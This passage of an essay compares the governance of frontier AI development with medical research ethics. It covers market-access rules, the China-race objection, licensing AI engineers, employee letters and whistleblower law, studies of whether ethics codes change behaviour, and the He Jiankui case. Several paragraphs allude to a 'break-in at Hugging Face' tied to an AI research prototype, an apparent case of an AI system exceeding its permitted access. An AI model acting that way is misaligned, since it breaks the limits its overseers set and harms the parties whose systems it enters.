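A country can keep a model from its public for a while. In March 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT there. To return to this one medium-sized market, OpenAI added privacy information and an age check, and it restored the service about four weeks later.

Refusing a model because of how a company developed it abroad is harder. In Britain, Getty Images sued Stability AI for training an image generator on its photographs, but dropped the central claim because it could not show that the training had taken place there. In November 2025 the High Court also rejected Getty's remaining copyright claim, because the model did not store copies of the photographs. By contrast, the preamble to the EU's AI Act says that any developer that puts a general-purpose model on the European market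 should respect EU copyright rules, wherever the training happened.

An AI safety rule could work the same way. A government would allow the sale of a frontier model only if the developer produced records of the training run, showed that an independent committee had approved the run, and let inspectors into the data centre, even one in another country. The developer would also have to disclose any earlier models it had used to build the product. Otherwise it could train a powerful model in secret, use that model's answers to train a smaller one, and submit only the smaller one for approval.

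Online sales would weaken such a rule but not defeat it. Individuals could disguise their location and use a banned model, but banks, hospitals and government departments mostly would not, and they are valuable customers. The rule would have little effect on a model whose weights were already public.

As with a conference's registration rule, the biggest gap is that a company can still use the model internally. The EU's AI Act generally exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. China's 2023 rules on generative AI also leave out models that developers do not offer to the public. Refusing market access could therefore punish the company later, if it needed to sell something, but could not stop it from using the model in the meantime.

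### Would restraint hand the lead to China?

A frequent objection to restraint in one country is that its rival would carry on. Asked in May 2025 about a pause in AI development, US Vice President JD Vance worried that China would not pause too and that Americans would end up at the mercy of Chinese AI. If Vance is right, a code that bound only American engineers would delay dangerous models slightly and leave a rival government in control of them. Open weights strengthen the objection, since a Chinese company that publishes a model lets anyone use it, including people in the country that held back.

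How much a delay would matter depends on the size of the lead. The research group Epoch AI estimated in early 2026 that Chinese models had trailed American ones by about seven months on average since 2023. In December 2026 the best open-weight models are Chinese, and they are still some months behind the strongest American models on sale. The leading American companies also have better models that they have not released. If Chinese companies kept up their pace, America would probably keep its lead after a two-month pause but not after a year-long one.

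People who favour restraint doubt that companies that are behind would keep advancing at the same pace if the leaders slowed down. These companies can learn from the leaders' published research and train their own models on answers from the leaders' models. OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had evidence that DeepSeek had used OpenAI's models this way. A slowdown would leave them less to copy, and Chinese companies would still have trouble getting the best chips. But a follower that had caught up would have to rely on its own ideas, and nobody knows how fast it would then advance.

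Medicine offers some support to both sides. Between 2015 and 2024, the American share of the world's drug development programmes fell from 48% to 37%, while China's rose from 8% to 32%, according to *Ethical Challenges of Developing New Drugs Overseas*, an article in Public Citizen's newsletter *Worst Pills, Best Pills*. If Barwick and colleagues are right that a larger market caused much of this shift, at least for cancer drugs, weaker protection for American patients would not have prevented it.

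Competition still changed American policy. In June 2026 the US health department announced plans to make early trials quicker to start. *HHS, responding to China's rise, moves to fast-track early drug research* (Gardner, 2026) describes the plans as an attempt to draw trials back from overseas. Officials say they will keep the safeguards, and they have tightened inspections abroad at the same time. An AI code would probably come under similar pressure whenever a Chinese model did well, whether or not the code had slowed any American company.

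## Licences, professional discipline and the right to refuse

A company can move a trial abroad or find another investor, but a doctor who loses their medical licence cannot practise for any employer in the country. Professional discipline therefore puts pressure on individuals, but it can also protect them by giving them a good reason to refuse an order that would put their licence at risk.

### How the Declaration binds a German doctor

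The Declaration binds German doctors through a model code of conduct that the German Medical Association (Bundesärztekammer) writes. After the World Medical Association revised the Declaration in 2013, the Bundesärztekammer updated the code to refer to the new text instead of the 2008 version.

According to the Bundesärztekammer's *(Muster-)Berufsordnung für die in Deutschland tätigen Ärztinnen und Ärzte* (2026), this model code takes legal effect only when a state chamber of doctors adopts it and the supervisory authority approves. Every doctor must belong to one of these chambers. The process is slow. For example, Ärztekammer Westfalen-Lippe (2025) voted in March 2025 to change its section on research, the state ministry approved the change in October, and the official gazette printed it in December.

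The code also cites a particular version of the Declaration, as the FDA's old rule did. German doctors amended their model code in May 2026, nineteen months after the Declaration's latest revision. The Bundesärztekammer (2026) listed an updated reference among the proposed changes. Each chamber must then pass its own amendment, so the 2013 text will probably still apply to many German doctors in 2027.

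The medical chamber Ärztekammer Mecklenburg-Vorpommern describes the duty to consult an ethics committee as preventive professional supervision that protects researchers as well as patients. If someone complains about a doctor, the chamber investigates, and the doctor must answer its questions. The chamber can reprimand the doctor for a minor breach or take a serious one to a professional court. In Hesse, according to Universität Marburg, the court can issue a warning, impose a fine of up to €50,000, or find the doctor unworthy to practise. Suspending or revoking the licence requires separate proceedings.

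The same codes support doctors who refuse. Under the rules of the Landesärztekammer Baden-Württemberg, doctors may not take instructions from non-doctors on medical decisions. If a hospital manager tells a doctor to enrol a patient without proper consent, the doctor can answer that obeying would be misconduct.

### Doctors punished for unethical research

In July 1963 the cancer researcher Chester Southam arranged for doctors at the Jewish Chronic Disease Hospital in Brooklyn to inject live cancer cells into 22 seriously ill patients. Southam wanted to see how quickly their bodies would reject the cells. Nobody told the patients that the cells were cancerous. Three doctors at the hospital refused to take part because they thought the patients could not properly consent. Others gave the injections, and the three resigned.

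A member of the hospital's board took the matter to court, and the state began disciplinary proceedings. New York's Board of Regents found Southam and the hospital's medical director, Emanuel Mandel, guilty of unprofessional conduct and fraud or deceit. It suspended their licences for a year but stayed the suspension and put them on probation, so both could keep practising. Southam's colleagues later elected him president of the American Association for Cancer Research.

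Britain's General Medical Council was harsher with Andrew Wakefield, whose 1998 paper on twelve children suggested a link between the MMR vaccine and autism. In 2010, after a hearing that began in 2007, a panel found that Wakefield had acted dishonestly and had put children through invasive tests without the necessary ethics approval, and it struck him off the medical register. It also struck off a senior colleague, John Walker-Smith, but the High Court overturned the decision in 2012 because the panel had not adequately explained why it regarded Walker-Smith's tests as research rather than ordinary treatment.

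Such cases are rare. James Morrison and Peter Wickersham studied 375 doctors whom California's medical board had disciplined between 1995 and 1997. The most common reasons were negligence or incompetence, abuse of alcohol or drugs, bad prescribing, inappropriate contact with patients, and fraud. Unethical research was not among them. This may be because few doctors do research and ethics committees stop some bad plans early, or because enforcement is weak. In *AI's Hippocratic Oath*, Sharma (2025) describes American medical boards as lacking the staff and money to monitor doctors properly.

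### What AI lacks, according to Mittelstadt

By 2019 companies, governments and other bodies had published at least 84 sets of ethical principles for AI, many of which resembled the principles of medical ethics. *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI* (Mittelstadt, 2019) warned against expecting the AI principles to achieve similar results, because AI development lacked four things that had helped the medical principles work.

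One was a common aim. Doctors are supposed to promote the patient's health, and their duty to the patient can override their employer's wishes. AI developers have no equivalent of the patient, and their companies' main duty is to shareholders. This is still true in 2026, but the argument makes medical research look better than it is. A trial produces knowledge for future patients, and Southam's patients had nothing to gain from the injections. The Declaration exists partly because doctors' common aim did not protect people like them. Many AI developers now share a fear of losing control of the technology, but that fear does not give an engineer a duty to any particular person who could lodge a complaint.

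Mittelstadt also thought AI lacked a professional history. The American Medical Association wrote its first code in 1847, and doctors revised their standards after each scandal. AI developers come from many disciplines and had not gone through a comparable crisis. The break-in at Hugging Face may be such a crisis. A week after OpenAI disclosed its part in the break-in, more than a thousand AI company employees published a joint letter, but they asked the government for help instead of writing their own rules.

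Medicine also has tested ways of turning principles into decisions, such as ethics committees and precedents, while AI developers in 2019 mostly had vague words such as "fairness". Companies now routinely test new models for dangerous abilities, but a researcher quoted in Fortune (2026) said that developers had only "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior". A disciplinary tribunal normally judges professionals by what a competent colleague would have done, so it cannot blame an engineer for failing to make a powerful model safe if nobody knows how. It could still ask whether the engineer had isolated the model before testing it.

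The fourth gap was accountability. A negligent doctor may face a lawsuit, a medical board hearing and the loss of their licence. Governments have since placed some duties on AI companies, but an individual engineer still needs no licence to train a frontier model, so there is none for a tribunal to revoke.

### What the ACM and IEEE can do

The two best-known professional bodies in computing, the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) and the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), have codes of ethics and accept complaints against members. Their heaviest penalty is expulsion, which, as Mittelstadt points out, does not stop anyone from working. Neither body can discipline an engineer who never joined.

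The ACM can also exclude offenders from its journals and conferences, but it does not run NeurIPS, ICML or ICLR, where frontier researchers most want to publish.

Under a demanding rule in the ACM's code, members who cannot reliably predict a system's future risks should keep reassessing them while the system is in use, or not deploy it. A strict committee could find that many frontier developers had broken this rule. An engineer it expelled would suffer some embarrassment but could keep working as an engineer.

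### The developer's dilemma

In *The social dilemma in artificial intelligence development*, Strümke, Slavkovik and Madai (2021) argue that developers rarely refuse unethical work because one who refuses alone may lose a job to someone who will do it, even though society would be better off if every developer refused. Developers had often asked the three researchers at conferences whether they should take that risk.

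If a training run needs 20 engineers and the company can hire from a pool of 200, the run goes ahead unless at least 181 refuse. If only 50 refuse, they may all lose their jobs without delaying the run.

Strümke and colleagues propose a mandatory licence for everyone who develops medium-risk or high-risk AI. National associations would maintain the code and keep registers of developers, who could lose their licence for a serious breach. All 200 engineers in the example would then face the same penalty for taking part, so the company would have little to gain from replacing the first to refuse.

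Companies face a similar dilemma because none wants to slow down alone (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026). Strümke and colleagues think a licence would solve this too, since no company could find staff for the forbidden work.

The evidence from medicine for their theory is mixed. At the Brooklyn hospital, three doctors refused and the study went ahead without them, although every doctor there belonged to a profession with a code. In February 2006, California called off the execution of Michael Morales after two anaesthetists withdrew on ethical grounds. The state had brought them in to satisfy a federal judge and could not quickly replace them. It has not executed anyone since, though lawsuits and a governor's moratorium are also responsible.

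North Carolina's medical board threatened to discipline doctors who took part in executions. In 2009 the state's supreme court ruled that the board could not punish them for a role that state law required a doctor to fill. A professional code can help someone refuse an employer, but a government that wants the work done can overrule the profession.

### Sharma's licence for AI engineers

Sharma, a law professor at Fordham University, makes a similar but more detailed proposal for the United States. A federal board that included members of the public would license engineers who build commercial AI products. Colleagues or members of the public could report an engineer, and the board would investigate and hold a hearing in serious cases. Penalties would range from extra training and fines to loss of the licence. Engineers could also face malpractice suits, but courts would judge them by the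 accepted practice of their profession, which would protect those who had followed it.

Sharma expects licensing to help engineers refuse their employers' orders. A hospital cannot make a doctor see twice as many patients if that would mean negligent care. Similarly, if the profession prohibited releasing the weights of highly capable models, Meta could not make its engineers release them. Sharma said in an interview for *To Ensure AI Safety, a Hippocratic ‘Oath’ for Developers* (Gosier, 2026) that this would let engineers dissent from an order "without having to resign".

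A licence does not guarantee protection for an engineer who refuses work that breaches the code. An employer could still move the engineer to another project or find a different reason to dismiss them. The protection would be much stronger if a statute also forbade employers to punish people for following the code.

Responsibility is also hard to assign, because hundreds of people may work on one model. Sharma proposes holding the engineer who gives final approval responsible for the whole system. Other engineers already work this way. In 1981 two walkways collapsed at a hotel in Kansas City and killed 114 people. A steel contractor had proposed the fatal change to the design, but Missouri revoked the licences of the two engineers responsible for approving it.

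### Objections to a licence

A licensing scheme would have to define who counts as an AI engineer, a question that an earlier paper, quoted by Strümke and colleagues, called "a perfect definitional storm". A frontier model depends on people who collect data, write software, run data centres and test the result, and some of them already belong to other professions. Sharma would include anyone who trains models and let the licensing board decide about the rest.

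However, Sharma would exempt research laboratories and open-source projects, arguing that a physician who studies new treatments in a laboratory is not practising medicine. This would leave out some of the most dangerous work in frontier AI. A licence limited to commercial products might not have covered the people who built and tested the research prototype behind the Hugging Face break-in. The medical comparison also works only for laboratory research, since German doctors who study patients must follow their professional code, including the Declaration.

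The large companies might also capture the licensing body. Strümke and colleagues worry that companies would sponsor it and influence the code. Sharma points to medicine, where doctors usually hold most of the seats on licensing boards and have used them to limit competition. Her remedies include giving half the engineers' seats to people who no longer practise, and leaving enforcement to a separate agency such as the Federal Trade Commission. But most people who understand frontier models well enough to judge an engineer's work have worked for a frontier company, and many still own shares in it.

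Neither proposal accounts for AI agents. In June 2026 Anthropic reported that its Claude models were already writing most of the code it added to its own software (cited in Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). An agent has no licence to lose, and although the board could hold a human engineer responsible for the agents' work, someone who supervises hundreds of agents cannot read everything they produce. Agents would also make refusal less effective. If they cut the number of engineers needed for the training run from 20 to five, stopping the run would require 196 of the 200 to refuse.

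Finally, an American licence would not bind an engineer in a country that did not require one. Sharma told Gosier that the United States would not slow down unless its competitors agreed to do the same. A government could require a licensed engineer to approve any model sold in its market, but, like other market rules, this would miss models that companies used only internally.

### Speaking out without a licence

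AI company employees can object without first forming a profession. In "Pacing the Frontier", a statement published on 28 July 2026, staff at competing companies asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". All 1,134 of the first day's signatories worked at companies building frontier models, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026). By early August, Willison (2026) gave the number of signatories as 1,324.

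The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, so this was not a revolt against management. Even so, *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026), a copy of the first day's list, includes 267 people who withheld their names, almost a quarter of the total. They may have feared the consequences of signing.

The AI employees' letter asked for a way to slow everyone down later. It did not ask their employers or any other company to slow down yet, and its signatories did not promise to stop any work themselves. This made it easier to sign than the 1974 letter on recombinant DNA, because the biologists who signed that letter gave up specific experiments.

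Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, an Axios report based on more than two dozen sources, found that by November many staff at the two companies no longer believed their most powerful internal models could be released safely. Some thought the problem could be solved, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Employees also feared that executives would put profit before safety. OpenAI said it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might hold back even if doing so put it at a disadvantage, and that it had delayed training a recent model to improve security.

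Mills did not survey the workforce, so the report cannot show what share of employees held these views. It is also unclear whether their doubts contributed to Anthropic's delay. But the report suggests that concern had spread well beyond the few people who had resigned in protest.

One of those was Coxon, an Anthropic employee who left in September over safety concerns, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Fortune (2026) reports that Coxon accused Anthropic and OpenAI of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence". Axios' *AI insiders are sounding the alarm* (2026) described a similar series of departures in February. People who resign can speak more freely and attract attention, but they can no longer object in internal meetings, and the company can replace them with someone less worried.

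### What whistleblower law protects

OpenAI employees who reported problems used to risk losing a lot of money. Until May 2024 the company asked departing staff to sign agreements not to criticise it, and those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. OpenAI dropped the condition after journalists revealed it.

Some whistleblowers now have legal protection. Under California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, frontier developers may not retaliate against certain employees who report a catastrophic danger to the authorities or to a responsible manager. The act protects staff whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents, so an engineer who only trains models may not qualify. The largest developers must also provide an anonymous way to report concerns internally. The European Union's general whistleblower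 directive has covered reports of AI Act breaches since August 2026.

These laws protect people who report a danger, but do less for people who refuse to help create one. California's labour code protects an employee who refuses to break the law, but a training run that most experts consider reckless may still be legal, and an engineer who refused to work on it could not then rely on that protection. A doctor in Baden-Württemberg can cite a professional rule even if no other law forbids what the manager wants. A similar right to refuse is the most useful thing a licence could give AI engineers, provided the professional code named the work they could refuse.

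### How much bargaining power do AI staff have?

Frontier companies compete for a small number of experienced researchers. In 2025 Altman said that Meta had offered signing bonuses of $100 million to some of OpenAI's staff. Researchers this hard to replace should be able to influence what their employers do.

In November 2023 more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft unless the board reinstated Sam Altman, the chief executive it had just dismissed, and the board agreed within days. But the staff were almost unanimous, had a simple demand and already had an offer of other jobs. Many also stood to make money from a share sale that the crisis had put at risk. Employees who wanted to halt a training run would be more divided, and would probably lose money if they succeeded. They would also struggle to find equally well-paid work at a company that was not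 doing the same thing.

Google's staff won a smaller victory in 2018 without being unanimous. Thousands signed a petition against a Pentagon contract to analyse drone footage with AI, and about a dozen resigned. Google decided not to renew the contract, but the Pentagon continued the project with other contractors. Mittelstadt saw some hope in such protests, but noted that employees who put the public first often suffer serious personal consequences.

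In 2026, Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon labelled the company a supply chain risk. Hours later, OpenAI announced its own deal to supply models for classified networks, according to Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026). TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* reports that nearly a thousand employees of the two companies signed a letter urging their employers to resist the military's demands. Refusal by one company's staff, or even by its management, achieves little if a competitor will do the work.

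Employees could each pledge to stop work on a particular kind of training run once, say, 80% of the people needed for it, across all the leading companies, had made the same pledge. Nobody would have to refuse alone, and the pledge would not require a licence or a new law. But the employees would have to describe the forbidden run as precisely as the biologists described their experiments in 1974. They would also have to act while companies still needed them, because every task that AI agents take over reduces the number of people whose refusal matters.

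## Whether codes change what researchers do

A pledge among AI employees would work only if it changed how the people who made it later behaved. Sixty years of medical research under the Declaration of Helsinki should show whether a written code has that effect, but most studies measure things that are easier to count, such as whether doctors know the Declaration, cite it in papers or follow procedures like obtaining an ethics committee's approval. A doctor can do all of these and still treat participants badly, and one who has never read the Declaration may treat them well.

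### How many researchers know the Declaration

Most doctors who do research have heard of the Declaration, but fewer know what it requires. *A survey of attitudes toward clinical research among physicians* (Sumi, Murayama and Yokode, 2009) reports that in 2007 about 21% of 304 doctors at Kyoto University Hospital said they knew the Declaration "very well" and 74% said "to some degree". *An international survey of physicians regarding clinical trials* (Ito-Ihara, Hong and colleagues, 2013) describes a 2008 survey that also tested doctors' knowledge, at the same hospital and at Seoul National University Hospital. In Kyoto 97% of doctors said they knew the Declaration, but only 63% answered every question about it correctly; in Seoul the figures were 74% and 57%.

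*Training needs of health researchers in research ethics in Cameroon* (Ateudjieu, Tchio-Nighie and colleagues, 2022) reports interviews with 134 researchers. Two-thirds knew of the Declaration, 61% had read it and 51% had used it, and it was the best known of the guidelines they were asked about. *Awareness of Medical Professionals Regarding Research Ethics in a Tertiary Care Hospital* (Alahmad, Alshahrani and colleagues, 2023) reports that 11 of 48 researchers and more than half of the physicians at a hospital in Riyadh were unaware of it.

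Doctors in training know less about research codes. In *Biomedical research ethics in Cameroon*, a survey of medical residents and students, 57% did not know that the Declaration existed and only 13% knew its content. *Knowledge, attitudes, and practices of the ethics in medical research* reports that 37% of 924 junior doctors in Morocco knew the basic documents on research ethics. Only a fifth of those invited replied, and people with no interest in the subject were probably the least likely to reply.

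People seem to learn the Declaration mainly when they start doing research. Among 54 first-year doctoral students in Slovenia, 66% of those with research experience knew its content, compared with 29% of the others (*Knowledge of and attitudes towards medical research ethics*). Knowing the Declaration may therefore be as much a result of following the procedures as a cause, since students who must apply to an ethics committee have a reason to read the rules.

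Training may still help. In Cameroon, researchers who had received some ethics training had about three times the odds of claiming that they always sought ethics approval. But Ateudjieu and colleagues relied on self-reports, and researchers who already cared about approval may have been more likely to sign up for training.

### Citing the Declaration

Authors report ethics approval far more often than they mention the Declaration. *Reporting of ethical approval and informed consent in clinical research* (Wu, Howarth and colleagues, 2019) covers 1,284 studies published in five leading nursing journals between 2015 and 2017. It counts 93.7% as reporting approval, but this includes 59 studies whose authors said they had a waiver or did not need approval. If those 59 are not counted as reporting approval, the share is 89%. Only 14.1% of the 1,284 studies included a statement that the research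 conformed to the Declaration.

More than half of the papers that mentioned the Declaration came from the *European Journal of Cardiovascular Nursing*, where 63% of studies mentioned it. The share was 11.5% in the *International Journal of Nursing Studies* and zero in *Birth*. Yet authors in the first two journals reported approval at almost the same rate, 96.5% and 98.2%. Whether they mentioned the Declaration probably depended more on the journal's usual practice than on how they had run the study.

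*Ethics reporting practices in randomized controlled trials of physical therapy interventions* (Ferrarello, Viligiardi and Di Bari, 2018) found a similar gap in 80 trials of physiotherapy after a stroke. Of the trial papers, 65 reported ethics approval and nine mentioned the Declaration.

Citation counts are a poor measure of the Declaration's influence because they can understate or overstate it. A committee may apply the Declaration's principles to a study that never cites it, and a national law may already include them. An author can also paste in a stock sentence about the Declaration without reading it.

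### Approval in theses and papers

Evidence from Sri Lanka suggests that journals were not the main reason researchers sought ethics approval, because documented approval also became common in theses, which no journal screens. *Ethics Review Committee approval and informed consent* (Sumathipala, Siribaddana and colleagues, 2008) covers 291 postgraduate medical theses as well as papers from local and international journals. The share of theses that documented approval rose from 12.5% in 1989, the first year any did, to 75% in 2005.

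There were few theses each year, so those two figures exaggerate the change. Over five-year periods, the share documenting approval rose from 12% in 1986–90 to 52% in 1996–2000, and fell slightly to 49% in 2001–05. In the *Ceylon Medical Journal*, the country's main medical journal, two of 13 papers documented approval in 1999 and nine of 17 did in 2005. Over 2001–05, 42% of the journal's papers did, a slightly smaller share than among the theses. Among 79 papers that researchers working in Sri Lanka published in international journals, the share was 38%.

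Journals therefore can't explain the whole increase. But theses have to satisfy examiners, who can also require approval. The examining board for community medicine had done so since 1991. Even so, only 24% of master's theses and 49% of doctoral theses in that subject documented approval over the whole period, which began before the rule. Of the 291 theses, 20 included a copy of the approval letter.

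*Reporting ethical aspects in published research articles* (Chaturvedi and Somashekar, 2009) examined studies in the *Indian Journal of Psychiatry*. Between 2000 and 2007, the share that mentioned informed consent rose from 51% to 81%, but the share that mentioned committee approval rose only from two of 37 to four of 16. Only researchers at major institutions reported approval, and Chaturvedi and Somashekar suspected that some of the others had no committee to ask. Doctors can ask patients for consent on their own, but a code that requires independent review achieves little where no committee exists.

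### Did participants fare better?

In June 1966, two years after the WMA adopted the Declaration, Henry Beecher described 22 unethical studies in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. In one, researchers withheld an effective antibiotic from some patients with typhoid fever, and Beecher calculated that 23 of the patients who died would probably have lived with treatment. He also described the Willowbrook hepatitis experiments and the injections of cancer cells in Brooklyn.

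Researchers had done most of the work criticised in Beecher's "Ethics and Clinical Research" (1966) before the Declaration was adopted in 1964, so the paper doesn't prove that the Declaration had failed. Beecher also picked his examples to show that a problem existed, not to measure how common it was. A better guide to that is his review of 100 consecutive studies on people published in one excellent journal in 1964, 12 of which he judged unethical. Someone could have repeated the review every ten years, using the same standards, to see whether conduct was improving, though the result would still have depended on one reader's judgement and on how much the authors disclosed.

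Asking participants is a more direct test. Sumathipala and colleagues describe an earlier study in Bangladesh, where researchers had explained a trial of iron supplements in detail and obtained consent. Many participants did not understand that they could refuse or leave, and about half thought taking part was routine health care. The researchers had followed the consent procedure, but it had not given these participants a real choice.

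In the survey in Kyoto and Seoul, 31% of the Kyoto doctors who had worked on trials said they spent less than 15 minutes obtaining a participant's consent, compared with 47% in Seoul. The Kyoto doctors were also more likely to say they knew the Declaration. This is another small clue that codes affect practice, but the Kyoto doctors were older and more senior on average, and a comparison of two hospitals can't show that knowing the Declaration made doctors spend longer on consent.

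### Why comparing before and after does not settle it

Researchers almost certainly treat participants better now than they did in the 1950s, but it is much harder to say how much of the improvement is due to the Declaration. Between 1964 and 1975, Americans also saw the first funding rule on committee review, Beecher's paper, the Tuskegee scandal and the National Research Act. Comparing American research in 1960 and 1980 would measure the combined effect of these events and the Declaration.

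Suppose doctors in one country adopt a code in the same year that parliament passes a law on consent, and the share of studies with proper consent rises from 30% to 70%. In a neighbouring country with the same law but no code, it rises from 30% to 65%. If the two countries would otherwise have changed in the same way, the code accounts for about 5 of the 40 percentage points gained in the first country.

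The WMA addressed doctors everywhere at once, so there is no comparison group of doctors outside the Declaration's reach. The Declaration's effects are also hard to separate from those of other causes, because scandals prompted the WMA to revise the text and legislators borrowed from it. The journals' rule on trial registration was easier to assess because it had a clear deadline.

A fairer comparison may be possible in Germany, where each state chamber of doctors decides when to adopt a new version of the Declaration. Researchers could compare doctors in states that switched early with those in states that switched late. However, the 2013 and 2024 versions may be too similar for the switch to make a measurable difference.

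### An experiment with the ACM code

An experimenter can avoid these problems by showing a code to some people and not to others. In *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* (2018), McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill did this with 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers in the United States. Participants imagined they had just joined a company as lead developer. About half, chosen at random, learned that the company's culture rested on the ACM's code of ethics and saw a short version of it. The others learned only that the company had strong ethical standards.

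Each participant then read short descriptions of 11 dilemmas and, for each one, chose between two actions or answered that they were unsure. McNamara and colleagues based most of the dilemmas on questions developers had posted online. One resembled the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which engineers wrote software that made diesel cars run cleaner during official tests.

The code made no statistically significant difference to any of the 11 decisions, among either students or professionals. In the emissions case, 21 of the 49 professionals who had seen the code were willing to write the cheating software, compared with 21 of the 56 who had not.

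This is evidence against a large effect, but the experiment could easily have missed a modest one. With about 50 professionals in each group and answers split fairly evenly, it had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of roughly 27 percentage points, so it would probably have missed a change in one decision in ten. McNamara and colleagues also measured what people said they would do, which may differ from what they would do under pressure from a manager. The control group had heard about ethical standards too, so the experiment compared a specific code with a general appeal to ethics.

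The experiment tested whether reading the code is enough, and it seems that it isn't. It did not test a code backed by penalties, since no participant could lose a licence or a grant, or take a complaint to a professional body.

In the same paper, none of the 19 students who mentioned the Volkswagen scandal afterwards had agreed to write the cheating software, compared with 12 of the 44 who did not mention it. The students who followed the news may have been more careful to begin with, so this does not prove that the story changed anyone's mind. But it suggests that teachers of an AI code might do better to teach the break-in at Hugging Face than a list of principles.

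There seems to be no comparable experiment on people who build frontier AI, and the nearest evidence comes from surveys and interviews with software developers. In *Who Speaks for Ethics?* (2025), 14 of 22 developers whose priority was meeting deadlines said that this interfered with ethical considerations, as did 14 of 25 who put investors' expectations first. Both groups are very small. *Cost-of-Ethics Crisis* (2026), a study of how computer science students choose jobs, cites interviews in which AI engineers saw the harmful uses of their work as too many steps away to be their concern. Those who did see a problem often lacked the power to fix it. If that is typical, a code would have to advise engineers and also give them some authority to act.

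### Honesty pledges

Psychologists have tested the simpler idea that people behave better if they promise to do so just before they are tempted. In 2012 five researchers reported that people were more honest when they signed a declaration of truthfulness at the top of a form rather than the bottom. Their evidence came from two laboratory experiments, with 101 and 60 participants, and from 13,488 customers of a car insurer who had to report their mileage. Governments around the world spent time and money applying the idea.

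The finding did not replicate. *Signing at the beginning versus at the end does not decrease dishonesty* (Kristal, Whillans and colleagues, 2020), whose seven authors included all five from the original paper, reported six new experiments with 5,794 participants. One repeated the first laboratory experiment with 1,235 people. The position of the signature made no difference in any of the six experiments. The paper also reported that the mileage of the two groups of insurance customers had differed by about 15,000 miles before the test began, a gap that random assignment would rarely produce.

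In August 2021 Data Colada, a blog that examines the reliability of published research, presented evidence that the insurance data were fraudulent. The journal retracted the 2012 paper the following month, as its co-author Mazar (2023) reports.

Kristal and colleagues tested only the effect of where people sign a form, and warned against applying their result to oaths or honour codes in general. Studies of oaths have been a little more encouraging. *Commitment to honesty oaths decreases dishonesty* reports a series of experiments in several countries in which an oath reduced cheating slightly overall, though it increased cheating in one of them. In *Can We Commit Future Managers to Honesty?*, future managers playing a game sent dishonest messages 41% of the time if they could sign an oath and 56% of the time otherwise, but the difference could plausibly be due to chance.

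The largest test is *Effectiveness of ex ante honesty oaths in reducing dishonesty depends on content* (Zickfeld, Ścigała and colleagues, 2024). For the study, 21,506 people in Britain and the United States played an online game in which they could keep more money by evading tax. Some took one of 21 oaths and others took none. Ten of the oaths raised tax compliance by 4.5 to 8.5 percentage points. Neither experts nor laypeople could predict which oaths would work best, although the experts came closer. Whoever drafts an oath for AI engineers should therefore test several versions.

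These effects are real, and an oath takes almost no effort. But the players took the oath minutes before they were tempted, the honest choice was obvious, and only a little money was at stake. An engineer might sign a code on joining a company and face a hard decision three years later, when colleagues are arguing that the risky choice is the responsible one.

### He Jiankui and the edited embryos

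In November 2018 the Chinese biophysicist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited when they were embryos. He had tried to disable CCR5, the gene for a protein that HIV uses to enter cells. The girls' father had HIV, but doctors already had safe ways to prevent a father from passing on the virus. The editing exposed the girls to unknown risks, and they could pass the changes on to their own children.

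He Jiankui broke a norm that scientists had often stated publicly. In December 2015 the organisers of an international summit co-hosted by the Chinese Academy of Sciences had called it irresponsible to use embryo editing in a pregnancy until researchers had resolved the safety questions and society broadly agreed to it. The Chinese health ministry's rules on fertility treatment had forbidden it since 2003 but carried no criminal penalty.

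He clearly knew the ethical debate. As the news broke, a journal published a set of ethical principles for embryo editing that he had written with colleagues, though it later retracted the article. He also had a document purporting to show that a hospital's ethics committee had approved the work, and the parents had signed consent forms that described it as AIDS vaccine development. The hospital denied approving the study, and a court later found that He's team had forged ethics documents.

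Several scientists abroad knew some of this in advance. Matthew Porteus, a gene-editing researcher at Stanford, heard of the plan in early 2018 and told He it was wrong. Stephen Quake, who had supervised He at Stanford, urged him to obtain ethics approval. In April He emailed the Nobel laureate Craig Mello that a woman was pregnant. Mello objected to the experiment and asked He not to keep him informed, but remained an adviser to one of He's companies until the experiment became public. None of them alerted the public or managed to stop the experiment. They could tell from the norm that He was wrong, but it did not specify whom they should alert.

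Publicity stopped him. He's team had entered the study in China's trial register on 8 November, long after the pregnancy began, presumably because a journal would ask for a registration number. A reporter for *MIT Technology Review* found the entry and published the story on 25 November. More than 100 Chinese scientists condemned the work within about a day, and the government ordered He to stop. His university dismissed him in January 2019. A second woman was already pregnant, and a third child with edited genes was born that year.

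In December 2019 a court in Shenzhen sentenced He Jiankui to three years in prison and a fine of three million yuan, about $430,000, for practising medicine illegally. It also convicted two colleagues. The state news agency Xinhua reported that none of the three was qualified as a doctor. A medical board would therefore have had no licence to revoke, and the version of the Declaration then in force was addressed mainly to physicians. The court could imprison him anyway and, unlike the scientists who disapproved in private, had the power to establish what had happened. China has since made implanting an edited embryo a specific crime.

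The norm against heritable genome editing had some effect. It explains why He Jiankui worked in secret and why almost nobody defended him afterwards. When the Russian biologist Denis Rebrikov openly announced similar plans in 2019, he said he would seek permission, and Russia's health ministry called the idea premature. But disapproval was too weak and came too late to stop He, who believed he would be celebrated.

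An AI researcher who hears that a friend at another company is planning a reckless training run would be in much the same position as Porteus or Quake. A code could improve on the embryo-editing norm by requiring members to report such plans to a named body with the power to investigate.

### Do codes work slowly?

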